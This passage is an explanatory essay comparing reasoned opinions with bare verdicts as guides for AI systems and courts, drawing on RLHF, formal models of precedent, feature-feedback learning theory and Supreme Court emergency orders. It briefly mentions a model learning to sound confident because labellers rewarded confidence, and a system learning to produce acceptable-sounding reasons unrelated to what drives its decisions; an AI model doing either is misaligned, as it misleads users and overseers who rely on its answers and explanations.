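# Reasoned Opinions and Bare Verdicts as Guides for Extending Human Judgment to New Cases

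## What separates a reasoned opinion from a bare verdict?

A reasoned opinion records a decision and the decider's reasons for it. A bare verdict records only the outcome, such as "allowed", "forbidden" or "A is better than B". Courts issue both, as do ethics committees, content moderators and the people whom AI companies pay to judge their models' outputs. The difference matters most when somebody else must later decide a case that the original decider never saw. AI systems often have to do this, because nobody can rule in advance on every situation they will meet. Developers therefore collect human rulings on some cases and rely on the system to extend them to the rest.

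The ruler is the person or body whose judgment the system must extend, such as a judge, a manager, a citizens' panel or a crowd of paid raters. An extension is faithful if it decides the new case as the ruler would have. A faithful extension may still decide the case badly, because the ruler's judgment may be foolish.

### The dead client's debt

Suppose an AI agent handles a small firm's correspondence. A client has died leaving an unpaid loan, and the client's daughter asks by ordinary email whether there were any debts. The agent asks the partner in charge whether it may tell her about the loan, and he says no. Three facts in the file could explain his answer: the client had asked the firm to keep the loan secret, the daughter has shown no proof that she may act for the estate, and ordinary email is not secure enough for financial details.

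A month later the daughter writes again from the same address and attaches a court document that appoints her administrator of the estate. If the partner refused because of the client's request, the request still stands and the agent should refuse again. If he refused for want of authority, the obstacle has gone and the agent should tell her. If he refused because of the channel, the agent should keep the loan out of its e-mail and offer her the details through the firm's secure portal, which it could have done the first time. All three grounds fit the partner's "no" to the first message, and each calls for a different reply to the second. (In many countries an administrator has a legal right to learn of the estate's debts. The example sets that law aside, because the point is what this partner's ruling implies.)

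The operative ground is whatever in fact decided the case, whether or not the partner mentions it or knows it. One way to find it is to change only one fact and see whether his answer changes. The stated reason is what he says decided the case. The two can differ without any dishonesty. He may write "no authority" because that is the tidiest thing to put in a file, even though his memory of the client's request decided the case.

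An agent that learns only from verdicts can also settle on a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right verdict in past cases but isn't the reason for it. If every enquiry the firm refused last year happened to come from a relative, and every one it answered came from a solicitor, the rule "refuse relatives" gives the right verdict in every past case. The mistake stays hidden until the agent meets an out-of-distribution case, one unlike those it learned from, such as an enquiry from a relative who is also the administrator.

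Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay that compares judges with AI models, retells an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A father takes off his hat on entering a church to show his son how to behave, but the boy cannot tell from the act alone which features of it to copy. Caputo also discusses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who makes the general point that any two cases are alike in infinitely many ways and different in infinitely many others, so anyone who reasons from past cases needs some account of which similarities matter.

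### How verdicts train a model

In AI training, the usual bare verdict is a preference label, a record of which of two outputs a person prefers. Developers use many such labels to fit a reward model, which gives any output a numerical score. They then train the main model to produce outputs that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Caputo explains, it is attractive because nobody has to define a quality such as helpfulness, provided the raters can recognise it.

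The link between labels and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, each item has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one item is its share of the two strengths added together. If the strength is the exponential of a score r, the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is

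$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp r(A)}{\exp r(A) + \exp r(B)}$$

With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the probability that a person prefers A is about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability because only the gap matters. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. In practice, this happens in a loop. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) divides the loop into three steps: collecting new comparisons of the main model's recent behaviour, refitting the reward model to them, and training the main model on the new scores.

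One comparison has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when both results were equally likely beforehand. A more predictable result carries less. When A's score is 3 higher, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a 95 per cent chance of winning, and the label carries about 0.28 of a bit on average.

The partner's ruling shows how little a bare verdict settles. Each of the three facts in the file can be present or absent, which makes eight possible cases. A complete rule for the agent assigns "tell" or "refuse" to each case, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The partner's "no" settles one case and leaves 128 rules. If he adds that the lack of authority was enough by itself, he settles all four cases in which authority is missing and leaves 16 rules. If he also says that nothing else counted, only one rule remains.

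A sentence or two then gives as much guidance as eight separate rulings, provided that it is true. The exact wording also matters. In her second message the daughter has authority, so "lack of authority is enough to refuse" does not settle her case, but "nothing else counted" does. Legal theorists have built formal models of precedent around this sort of difference.

A reward model's scores are a measurable proxy for what people want, and the two can diverge once a system is optimized for the scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reward model as such a proxy, a single scale inferred from many comparisons and not an absolute measuring device. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about tests of legal compliance in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of ways to use law in designing AI systems. They cite Goodhart's law, that "when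 a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simple way for the proxy to go wrong. A labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and if that happens often, the reward model gives points for confidence and the main model learns to sound sure. The example also complicates the idea of a faithful extension. Confidence drove those labels, but a labeller asked for a reason would probably have said that the answer was more accurate. That reason explains the labels poorly but better reflects what the labeller cares about, so a mismatch between a stated reason and the actual cause of a label does not always count against the reason.

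### What a judicial opinion adds to a judgment

A court's judgment, in the narrow sense, is its order, such as rejecting the claim or requiring the defendant to pay. The opinion is the text in which the judges explain the order. In common-law countries, the opinion matters well beyond the parties because a decision serves as precedent, an authority for later cases with similar facts or legal issues.

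Lawyers read an opinion for its holding and the facts on which the holding rests. The holding is the rule that the court needed to reach its result, and later courts must follow it. Anything the judges say beyond what the result required is *obiter dictum*, a remark in passing, which later courts may find persuasive but don't have to follow.

Caputo warns that it is harder than it seems to separate a rule from the facts that illustrate it, and that lawyers often use the facts of an old case to argue over what its holding means. He adds that opinions contain far more information than the decision itself needs, and that later judges can use the excess. In his example, *Gertz v. Robert Welch*, the US Supreme Court set different defamation rules for private people and public figures. The opinion also describes Gertz's position in life and explains which parts of it affected his classification.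 A later court can therefore compare a new plaintiff with Gertz point by point, whereas the order alone would show only that Gertz won.

The partner could write an opinion with the same structure in three sentences. "Do not tell her, because she has shown no authority to act for the estate. She wrote by ordinary e-mail. If she becomes the administrator, use the portal." The first sentence contains the holding. The second gives a fact that may or may not have affected his decision. The third concerns a case that was not before him, so a court would treat it as a remark in passing. It may still be the most useful sentence for the agent, because the agent has to predict what the partner would decide, and any honest remark of his is evidence of that, whether or not it is binding.

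Legal systems require reasons partly for purposes that have little to do with prediction. According to Kolt and colleagues, giving reasons makes decisions legitimate, since it allows oversight and treats the people affected as capable of reasoning, and it partly makes up for the public's inability to watch officials at work. In American administrative law, the legality of an agency's decision can depend on the reasons the agency gave for it. A reason can serve these purposes without being the decider's actual motive, so the long legal practice of requiring reasons is only weak evidence that they help anyone extend a ruling to new cases.

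### Guidance built from past rulings

Caputo holds that law and AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, share one structure. A judge finds patterns in precedents and projects them onto a new dispute, and a language model does the same with its training data and a new prompt. Caputo calls the model's answer "a kind of holding". When several projections fit the past equally well, both judge and model need something more to choose between them. In Caputo's account, the judge then gives reasons that inform whoever decides next, but preference labels don't include such reasons.

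Some researchers have tried to build the AI equivalent of a body of precedent. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a four-stage process and illustrates it with requests for legal advice. The researchers collected 33 starting cases, many of them from an online forum. In six workshops, 20 legal experts then discussed which kinds of AI response would suit such cases and which facts their answers depended on. For a mobile-game company that sells its users' data, these facts included where the company operates and whether minors play the games. A language model then varied the starting cases by changing such facts. In the last stage, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each of five possible responses is, on scales from 1 to 5, without giving reasons. Reasons thus help to choose the cases, but a finished entry needs only the case and a judgment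 of which responses suit it.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, deliberately leave out reasons because full arguments take too much labour. Their participants moderated Reddit comments or rated the toxicity of social media posts. For each new item, they saw 15 similar past items with their verdicts and marked which were good precedents, but "not why it is so". The verdicts on those precedents then determined the decision. In four of the five groups tested, decisions made this way matched the group's known decisions more often than decisions based on written guidelines did. The advantage was 16 to 23 percentage points when people chose the precedents and 21 to 33 when a language model chose them. When people saw the same past items but could decide freely, the advantage over guidelines in those four groups was no longer statistically significant.

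Bare verdicts can evidently give considerable guidance on new cases. But no group in the experiment worked from precedents with reasons attached. Chen and Zhang also drew precedents and test items at random from the same collections, so the new cases were of the same kind as the old, unlike the daughter's second message.

There is also a principled case for leaving reasons out. In *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, Caputo (2024) describes Sunstein's view that the justification for a legal decision matters less than the decision itself, because people with incompatible philosophies can often agree on an outcome, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. If the firm's three partners all vote no, one to protect secrecy, one for lack of authority and one because of the channel, an opinion that gives only one of these reasons misreports why the other two voted no.

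But the bare record of three votes to none is no more useful to the agent. If each partner's reason were on file, the agent could work out how they would vote on the second message. They would vote two to one for telling the daughter and two to one against telling her by e-mail, which leaves the portal as the way to tell her. When the people making a ruling disagree about the reasons for it, that is a reason to distrust a single joint rationale, and perhaps to record several.

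In a later essay, Caputo goes further than the repositories. He proposes that members of the public deliberate about how AI systems should act in particular cases, and that developers feed back both the decisions and the reasons as fixed points for future behaviour. The proposal is untested, and he acknowledges that it inherits a problem from law, where judges can reach a result first and find the justification afterwards. Sunstein thinks Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes did this in *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision that upheld compulsory sterilization. On his reading, Holmes favoured the outcome on a sweeping principle of public welfare and then supplied analogies to support it. A later judge who took those analogies as the ground of the decision would extend it wrongly.

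### Two hypotheses

Reasons may help a system extend a person's judgment to new cases more faithfully. They exclude many of the rules that a verdict alone leaves open, and they steer the system away from shortcuts. If this hypothesis is right, a system that learns from rulings with reasons should match the person's later decisions more often than one that learns from the same rulings without reasons, and the advantage should be largest on cases unlike the training cases.

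The rival hypothesis is that a verdict is already an imperfect proxy for what the judge cares about, and a stated reason adds a second proxy with faults of its own. Judges may be mistaken about why they decided as they did, and a system rewarded for giving acceptable reasons may learn to produce them whatever drives its decisions. If this hypothesis is right, the advantage of reasoned opinions over bare verdicts should shrink or reverse where the stated reasons differ from the real ones, or where training rewards the reasons themselves.

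Each hypothesis could hold in some settings and fail in others. Suppose the partner wrote "no authority, and nothing else counted" when his actual reason was the client's request for secrecy. An agent that had his opinion would tell the daughter about the loan when her second message arrived, despite that request, whereas an agent that had only his "no" might well ask him again.

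## How far does a ruling reach with and without its reasons?

### Counting the rules that remain

The three facts in the partner's file allowed 256 possible rules. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 possible cases and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. If any of those rules could be the right one, a ruling on one case gives no information about any other, and only rulings on all 1,024 cases would identify the right rule. Anyone who wants to generalise from fewer rulings has to assume something about the form of the rule.

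Suppose, for simplicity, that each request has ten features, each present or absent, and that a request is allowed if it meets all of a rule's conditions and refused otherwise. For each feature, a rule can require its presence, require its absence or ignore it, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules. Now suppose the ruler allows one request, and the record contains only its ten features and the word "allowed". A rule that fits must, for each feature, either require the value this request had or ignore the feature, which leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules. They range from "allow everything" to "allow only requests that match this one in all ten features".

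If the ruler adds that no features matter except two he names, the rule must ignore the other eight. It may still require or ignore each of the two, so 4 rules remain. If he says instead that those two both matter, perhaps with others, the rule must require both but may require or ignore each of the other eight, so 2⁸ = 256 rules remain. Both statements together leave only the rule that requires those two features and ignores the rest.

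The statement about what does not matter is much more informative than the one naming the relevant features, because it divides the number of rules by 256 instead of 4. People probably also leave it out more often, since they tend to explain a decision by mentioning what influenced them and not the many facts that made no difference.

Ten more bare verdicts can also identify the rule if someone starts from the allowed request and changes one feature at a time, as in the test for an operative ground. Such a series rarely arises in normal business. If every relative who wrote to the firm used ordinary e-mail, no number of verdicts on their letters would show which of the two features mattered.

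### Two accounts of what a precedent settles

A rule made of conditions can be applied as a checklist. In hard cases, though, some facts favor one side and some the other, and the person deciding has to weigh them. Researchers who study legal reasoning with formal tools call such a fact a factor, and they describe a past case by its factors and its outcome.

The legal theorist Larry Alexander has defended a strict view of precedent, on which a court's announced rule binds later courts wherever it applies, unless they have the power to overrule it. Most legal theorists think courts have more freedom. Courts also distinguish earlier cases, declining to follow one because the new case differs in a relevant way. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond accounts for this by treating a precedent as a judgment about the balance of reasons in one set of facts, and the philosopher John Horty developed the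 idea into a formal model. Its core requirement, as Horty and Bench-Capon (2012) state it in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, is that later decisions be consistent with how earlier ones balanced the reasons.

Horty set out two models, and they differ in whether the court's stated reason does any work. Let X be the set of factors in a past case that side s won, and Y the set of factors in a new case. Write X_s for the factors in X that favour s and X_o for those that favour the opponent. In the result model, the new case must also go to s if

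$$X_s \subseteq Y_s \quad \text{and} \quad Y_o \subseteq X_o$$

The new case must contain every factor for side s that the old one had, and no factor for the opponent that the old one lacked. This is *a fortiori* reasoning. If s won the old case, it must also win the new one, where its position is at least as strong.

The reason model adds the court's stated reason R, which is some or all of the factors in X_s. By deciding for s on the ground R, the court ranked R above everything that the opponent had. The new case must then go to s if

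$$R \subseteq Y_s \quad \text{and} \quad Y_o \subseteq X_o$$

Under Horty's own definition, a decision is compulsory when the opposite decision would contradict a ranking set by earlier courts. Prakken proves in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* that the short test above gives the same answer whenever the precedents do not already contradict one another.

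If a court gives every favourable factor as its reason, R equals X_s and the two models agree. A reason with fewer factors reaches further because more new cases contain all of them.

*Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) gives a worked example. An airline refuses to carry a passenger's pet crocodile, which is on a leash or in a cage. A court finds no discrimination because the animal is a safety or hygiene risk. The next passenger brings an assistance dog that is also leashed and also a risk. The court may not rule for her on the ground that the dog is leashed, since the first court ranked the risk above the leash, but it may rule for her because the dog is an assistance animal, and it does. A third passenger then brings an assistance dog without a leash. Under the reason model he must win, because the second court ranked "assistance animal"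 above the risk. Under the result model the court could rule either way, because the second passenger also had the leash in her favor and he does not.

Bare outcomes can also conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), which applies the theory of precedent to machine classifiers, describes a plaintiff who won one case and a second plaintiff who lost despite having more factors in his favour and fewer against him. Those two rulings can require opposite outcomes in a third case.

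Even the result model needs more than a bare verdict, because somebody has to list the factors and say which side each one favours. Mullins links the model to the jurist Arthur Goodhart, who held that a precedent binds through its material facts and its outcome. Mullins grants that the court's opinion may be needed to find out which facts were material. An agent that has only the client's file and the word "no" must guess what the factors were and which side each one favoured.

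*Towards a generalized Reason model* (Thoelke, 2024) proposes that AI systems acquire norms through Horty's reason model, as a middle course between writing the norms by hand and learning them from data.

### The debt, factor by factor

The partner's three possible grounds for refusing the daughter become factors here: secrecy (p1), her lack of authority (p2) and the insecure channel (p3). Suppose two factors favoured telling her: she was a close relative (d1), and she stood to lose money without the information (d2). The partner refused. Now she writes a third time. She has proved her authority, uses the secure portal and no longer stands to lose money, so the new case contains only p1 and d1.

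The result model leaves the new case open because p2 and p3 are absent, so the grounds for refusing are weaker than before. Under the reason model, if the partner gave the client's request as his reason, the agent must refuse, because the request still stands and has already outweighed the only factor on the other side. If he gave the lack of authority as his reason, the case is open because that factor is missing.

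The five factors can combine in 32 ways, so it is possible to count how many cases one refusal settles.

| What the record holds | Cases settled as "refuse", out of 32 | The third message |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict and the factors | 4 | open |
| Reason: secrecy and lack of authority together | 8 | open |
| Reason: secrecy | 16 | refuse |
| Reason: lack of authority | 16 | open |

Suppose, however, that the partner wrote "the client asked for secrecy" when his real reason was the insecure channel. He would have told her everything through the portal. An agent following the record will now refuse the third message for a reason the partner did not act on, and will have no sign that anything is wrong. Of the 16 cases that his stated reason settles, 8 involve no insecure channel. Another 8 cases, with an insecure channel but no request for secrecy, stay open although his real reason would have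 settled them.

The bare verdict settles four cases, all correctly, whichever factor or combination of factors moved him. Those cases contain all three factors for refusing, so every reason he could have had applies to them. In effect, the result model settles only the cases that would come out the same under every possible reason. A stated reason extends the ruling to more cases, but whether those are settled correctly depends on the reason being true.

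The cautious approach gives very little guidance when there are many factors. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) considers a legal domain with 26 factors, which allow about 67 million possible cases. Under the result model, a court can nearly always find some factor that distinguishes a precedent. The reason model reduces this problem, but "far from completely". The paper proposes dividing a case into issues and applying precedents to each issue separately. No issue depends on more than five things, so 32 rulings can settle any one issue, and fewer than 150 would settle the whole scheme even without reasons. A ruler who gives separate yes-or-no answers on secrecy, authority and the channel thus supplies much of what an opinion would, though he still has to say how the three answers combine.

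### Ways for a reason to lose its force

The daughter's court document removed a factor for refusing her. It might also be a new factor for telling her, since people tend to think an administrator has a claim to know. If so, the third message contains a factor for telling her that the first lacked. The reason "secrecy" then no longer settles whether to tell her, because the partner never ranked secrecy above proven authority.

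Prakken proves in general that treating the absence of a factor as a point for the other side never changes what the result model requires, but can undo what the reason model requires. If every absence counted this way, each favourable factor missing from the new case would become a new opposing factor, and the reason model would require only what the result model requires.

Horty suggests deciding separately for each factor whether its absence matters. For example, a defendant's bribery of an employee supports a claim that he stole a trade secret, but the absence of bribery need not count in his favour. Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley, who built early systems for legal reasoning with cases, would count an absence only where a judge has said that it matters. The partner could address this in one sentence by writing that the client's request holds even against someone with authority.

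Later readers can also weaken a reason by narrowing it. A court that dislikes a precedent's consequences may declare that the decision also rested on facts the earlier court never gave as part of its reason. Mullins cites the English doctrine of common employment, under which a worker injured by a colleague could not hold the employer liable. The House of Lords avoided the doctrine by reading the old cases as limited to colleagues engaged in the same activity. Mullins proves that if courts may narrow any reason as far as its facts allow, the reason model again collapses into the result model. An agent that adds a condition to the partner's reason whenever it dislikes the outcome would likewise end up with little more than his verdicts.

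A reason is harder to narrow once it has been given in more than one case. Suppose one court finds for a passenger because her leashed dog is an assistance animal, and another gives the same reason for a dog that has its own ticket but no leash. A later court cannot then read the shared reason as "assistance animal on a leash", because that would not fit the second case. Mullins regards this as a matter of coherence more than a strict legal bar, so a court could still narrow one case alone but would struggle to justify it. He also cites Lamond's observation that courts rarely state the ground of a decision expressly, and that the substance of the decision binds, whatever the wording. In practice, then, later readers often put together the reason that the formal model calls R.

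### Factors that come in degrees

Many relevant facts are matters of degree, such as how secure a channel is or how large a loss is. The literature calls these features dimensions. When Horty extended his two models to dimensions, he found that they coincided, so a court's stated reason no longer added anything to its result.

Prakken uses a tax example, given here with slightly different numbers. A man spent 30 months abroad and earned 60 per cent of his income there. The court held that his domicile for tax had changed and said that 18 months abroad was enough. A second taxpayer has been abroad for 24 months and has earned 75 per cent of her income there. The precedent ought to settle her case, since she has been abroad for more than 18 months and has earned a larger share of her income there than he did.

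But Horty's model lets a court treat any value as a reason for either side. The court can count the fact that her stay lasted no more than 24 months as a reason against a change of domicile. The first taxpayer stayed longer, so the first court never decided that its reasons outweighed this one, and the second court is free to distinguish the precedent. A court can do this whenever the new case is weaker than the old one on any dimension, so the precedent binds only cases that are at least as strong on every dimension, as in the result model.

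Rigoni (2018), in *Representing dimensions within the reason model of precedent*, set out to restore the difference by giving each dimension a switching point, a value or range of values where it stops favouring one side and starts favouring the other. In Prakken's version of the tax example, a stay of 18 months or more favours a change of domicile, 6 months or less counts against it, and anything in between favours neither side. For income earned abroad, the limits are 60 and 30 per cent. A stay of 24 months is then a weaker reason for a change than 30 months, but the court can no longer present it as a reason against one.

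Prakken objects that it is often hard to say in general which side a value favours. Sixty per cent might count for a change in one case and against it in another, depending on the other facts. But it is usually obvious that a higher percentage strengthens the argument for a change, and his alternative relies only on knowing this direction. Under it, a precedent settles a new case if the new case is at least as strong as the stated reason on every dimension the reason mentions, regardless of the other dimensions.

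The proposals give different answers when the second taxpayer's income changes. All the cases below involve a stay of 24 months.

| Income earned abroad | Result model, and Horty's first model with dimensions | Rigoni's switching points | Prakken's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | open | changed | changed |
| 50% | open | changed | changed |
| 25% | open | open | changed |

As Prakken acknowledges, his model's simplicity has a drawback, shown in the last row. A court might well regard a very low foreign income as an exception to the 18-month rule, but the model cannot mark it as one. A decision-maker can avoid this by naming a threshold for every dimension, for example that 18 months is enough when at least 60 per cent of the income comes from abroad. That reason is safer but applies to fewer cases. Horty proposes a different repair in *Modifying the reason model*. It avoids the collapse,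 but Prakken doubts that readers could easily find the reference values it needs in real decisions.

The partner faces the same choice. If he writes only that the channel was insecure, the agent cannot tell whether an encrypted e-mail would still be a reason to refuse. He can settle this by writing that anything short of the portal is too insecure.

### Corrections that name a distinguishing feature

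The models of precedent determine which cases a ruling settles, but not how often a learner will be wrong about the rest. Learning theory addresses this by counting mistakes. In *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018) analysed a learner that receives a small reason with each correction.

In each round of the procedure, the learner gives a verdict on a new case and names an earlier case that it treats as similar. If the verdict is right, the teacher says nothing. If it is wrong, the teacher gives the correct verdict and names one feature that separates the two cases. For example, the learner classifies a seahorse as a mammal because it resembles a horse, and the teacher replies that it is a fish and that it lives in water. The feature only has to separate the seahorse's group from the horse's, so living in water is enough here, even though it would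 be a poor definition of a fish because some mammals live in water too.

The analysis assumes that all cases fall into m groups, which the learner doesn't know. Every case in a group has the same verdict, and any two groups with different verdicts can be told apart by a single feature. The learner keeps a list of past cases, each with a set of conditions. When a new case meets the conditions of a listed one, the learner copies its verdict. If the copied verdict is wrong, the learner adds a condition to the listed case that excludes any case with the feature the teacher named. When no listed case applies, the learner uses a default verdict, and if the default is wrong, it adds the new case to the list.

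Dasgupta and colleagues prove that this learner makes at most m² mistakes. Each mistake adds one condition to the list. The list holds at most one case from each group, so it has at most m entries. Each entry has at most m conditions, because every condition after the first permanently excludes a whole group. With five groups, the learner makes at most 25 mistakes, however many features the cases have. In a trial with 101 animals, 21 yes-or-no features and seven classes, the learner made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly, even though the program standing in for the teacher picked distinguishing features at random.

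The guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, even one that an opponent has arranged to cause as many errors as possible, so new cases need not resemble old ones. But it depends on someone correcting every mistake. It also limits only the total number of errors, not when they occur, so the learner may still get the first case of an unfamiliar kind wrong.

*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) shows how much reasons can contribute by comparing learners with and without them. In one example, each case has infinitely many yes-or-no features, and a single feature determines the verdict. A learner that is told a distinguishing feature when it errs makes at most one mistake. It answers "no" to everything, citing a case in which every feature is absent, until its first error, when the teacher names the feature that matters. A learner that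 sees only labels can keep making mistakes forever, because an opponent can always find a case on which half the remaining candidate features point to "yes" and half to "no".

The contrast is smaller when the number of features is finite. If a learner always follows the majority of the remaining candidates, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes no more than 10 mistakes with 1,024 features and no more than 19 with a million. Reasons still help, but many people who give rulings could accept 19 mistakes instead of one. For more complicated rules, reasons also reduce computing time. Dasgupta and colleagues show that their learner can efficiently learn a class of rules of the form "these conditions together, or those conditions together". Earlier research had found rules of this general form intractable to learn from labels alone.

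A reason can also add nothing to a verdict. Bar Oz and colleagues construct a teacher whose only explanation is, in effect, that this case is this case. The best possible learner then makes exactly as many mistakes in the worst case as it would with labels alone. An opinion that rests on "all the circumstances" comes close to giving this kind of explanation.

These results assume that the teacher is always right. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) allows wrong labels or misleading features in a limited number of exceptional cases. Dasgupta and Sabato show that if a learner accepts every such answer as correct and adds groups to fit it, a concept with one group may need more groups than there are features. Their learner adds a condition only after enough cases have pointed to the same feature, and it deletes entries that have become too complicated.

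*Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) presents a simpler method that makes at most m(m − 1) + mk mistakes with m groups and k exceptions. For five groups and three exceptions, the limit is 35 mistakes. The earlier method's limit is 168 if all three exceptions may involve the same misleading feature.

If the teacher names a feature that does not separate the two cases, the learner can spot the error and ignore the feature. But as Dasgupta and Sabato point out, a feature may separate the two cases without separating the groups they belong to, and the learner cannot find that error by inspecting those two cases. The partner's misleading reason had this second kind of error. The client had asked for secrecy, so nothing in the file contradicted the partner.

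When a learner receives labels alone, k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes to its total, plus a smaller amount that grows with the square root of k. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that faulty reasons, given as distinguishing features, can add far more. If a learner with a perfect teacher would make at most d mistakes, k faulty rounds can raise that limit to (k + 1)d + k, and for some problems no method does much better. Each faulty round may thus add about d mistakes.

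The proof uses secret sharing, a cryptographic technique that splits a secret into pieces so that any d of them are enough to recover it, while fewer give no information about it. Here the pieces are the teacher's features. A wrong label leads the learner to cite a wrongly decided case. Every piece it collects by comparison with that case is useless, but the learner cannot discover this until it has made d mistakes.

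No human ruler gives reasons in this form, and the damage depends heavily on the problem. For the hidden groups in the original analysis, Sabato's limit rises by only m for each exception, while d is of the order of m². A learner can also ignore the reasons and use only the labels, so the best possible learner never does worse with the reasons than without them. The heavy losses can therefore occur only in problems that are hard to learn from labels alone. An agent that always accepts the ruler's reasons lacks this protection and may do worse than one given only the verdicts.

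## What happens when courts must follow rulings that give no reasons?

American judges often have to work from something close to a bare verdict. When a trial judge blocks a government policy, the government can ask the Supreme Court to stay (suspend) the judge's order while the case continues. The Court often agrees in a paragraph or less, and judges in similar cases must then decide how broadly its ruling applies. Lawyers call these temporary rulings interim orders, and they call the stream of requests for them the emergency docket. Critics call it the shadow docket.

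Such rulings are now common. According to a ProPublica analysis republished by Techdirt in July 2026, the term that ended in October 2025 was the first in which the Supreme Court decided more cases this way than after argument in open court. *How Trump Has Benefited From the Supreme Court's 'Shadow Docket'* (Greene, 2026) reports that President Trump has made significantly more emergency requests than any other recent president, and that most of the responses have favoured him.

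The Supreme Court's unexplained rulings provide something close to a natural experiment. Lower courts extend these rulings to new cases, and sometimes the Court later publishes a full opinion that shows whether they predicted its view correctly. But lower courts must also apply the Court's older precedents until the Court itself overrules them, even when they expect it to do so. A judge may therefore predict the Court's decision correctly and still have a duty to rule the other way.

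### From *South Bay* to *Boyle*

In February 2021, in the second *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom*, the Supreme Court blocked California's pandemic ban on indoor worship but let the state keep a cap on attendance and a ban on singing. The justices who voted for this result wrote several opinions, none with majority support. Three weeks later, a church in Santa Clara County asked for the same relief. Its county had banned all indoor gatherings, religious or not, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had refused to step in. In *Gateway City Church v. Newsom*, the Supreme Court called that refusal an error and said that *South Bay* "clearly dictated" the outcome. The Court thus faulted the Ninth Circuit for not extending an order for which the justices had no agreed reason.

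The Court explained itself a little more in *Trump v. Wilcox* in May 2025. President Trump had dismissed members of two independent agencies, one of them the National Labor Relations Board, although the law allowed dismissal only for cause. In 1935, *Humphrey's Executor* had upheld a similar law for the Federal Trade Commission. The Court temporarily let the dismissals stand because it thought the government was likely to show that the two agencies exercise "considerable executive power". It added that the Federal Reserve was different, calling it a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" with its own historical tradition, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*.

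Two months later, in *Trump v. Boyle*, the Court also stayed a trial judge's order reinstating members of a third agency, saying that *Wilcox* "squarely controlled" the case. It explained that interim orders "are not conclusive as to the merits" but "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases". Judges have argued ever since about how much weight to give these orders and which cases are "like". A stated reason would help most with the second question, because it would show how a new case must resemble the old one.

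### How much an unexplained ruling decides

The Court faced this problem long before the emergency docket grew. It used to decide many appeals by summary affirmance, upholding a lower court's judgment without full briefing, argument or an opinion. In *Mandel v. Bradley* (1977), it held that such a ruling binds lower courts only on "the precise issues presented and necessarily decided".

*Mandel* shows why the limit matters. A federal court had struck down Maryland's early filing deadline for independent candidates because the Supreme Court had affirmed, without an opinion, a ruling against an early deadline in Pennsylvania. But Pennsylvania also gave candidates only 21 days to collect signatures, while Maryland did not. The Pennsylvania ruling could have rested on the two burdens together, so it did not settle whether an early deadline was unlawful by itself. Under this rule, an unexplained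 decision binds later courts in about the same cases as it would under the result model, which ignores the court's reasons.

In *A Response to The Foreshadow Docket* (2026), McFadden, a federal trial judge, and Kapoor, a Justice Department official, apply the same idea to interim orders. In their view, lower courts must follow an order that grants relief if a majority of the justices supports an opinion explaining it. Without a majority opinion, such an order works like a summary affirmance and settles only what the Court must have decided to grant relief. An unexplained refusal of relief generally settles nothing. By this standard, *South Bay* should work like a summary affirmance, but in *Gateway City* the Court expected the Ninth Circuit to extend it to a county rule that treated worship like any other gathering.

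An emergency order that gives reasons can guide many later cases. In 2006 the Court ruled on an emergency application in a short opinion, *Purcell v. Gonzalez*, which guides judges on changes to voting procedures. McFadden and Kapoor count nearly 500 later cases that cite it.

McFadden and Kapoor are replying to the law professor Bert Huang, who thinks an emergency ruling is "no more 'the law,' than a draft opinion would be", because the Court has made only a revisable guess about what the law will turn out to be. Huang would let a court disregard that guess when it gives final judgment, but not when it decides whether to pause matters until the Supreme Court can review them. McFadden and Kapoor answer that courts do treat these rulings as precedent. They also report that, outside death-penalty cases, the eventual decision on the merits has been consistent with the Supreme Court's stay in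 virtually every case. That is good evidence about what will happen later in the same case, but it doesn't establish how far the stay extends to a different one.

A stay does not always predict how a court will later rule in the same case. In *Merrill v. Milligan* in February 2022, the Supreme Court stayed an order that Alabama redraw its congressional map. In June 2023 it upheld the same order. Justice Kavanaugh voted with the majority both times. When he voted for the stay, he explained that the election was too close for a change of map and that the stay was "not a decision on the merits". Someone who saw only the stay, without his explanation, would probably have expected Alabama to win.

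### The Social Security stay

The fullest judicial debate about unexplained orders is in the Fourth Circuit's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026). In early 2025 the agency opened its records, including bank details and medical histories, to a team from President Trump's new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Three organisations sued on behalf of their members. In April 2025 a judge in Maryland issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the team from most of the data, and explained the decision in a 148-page opinion.

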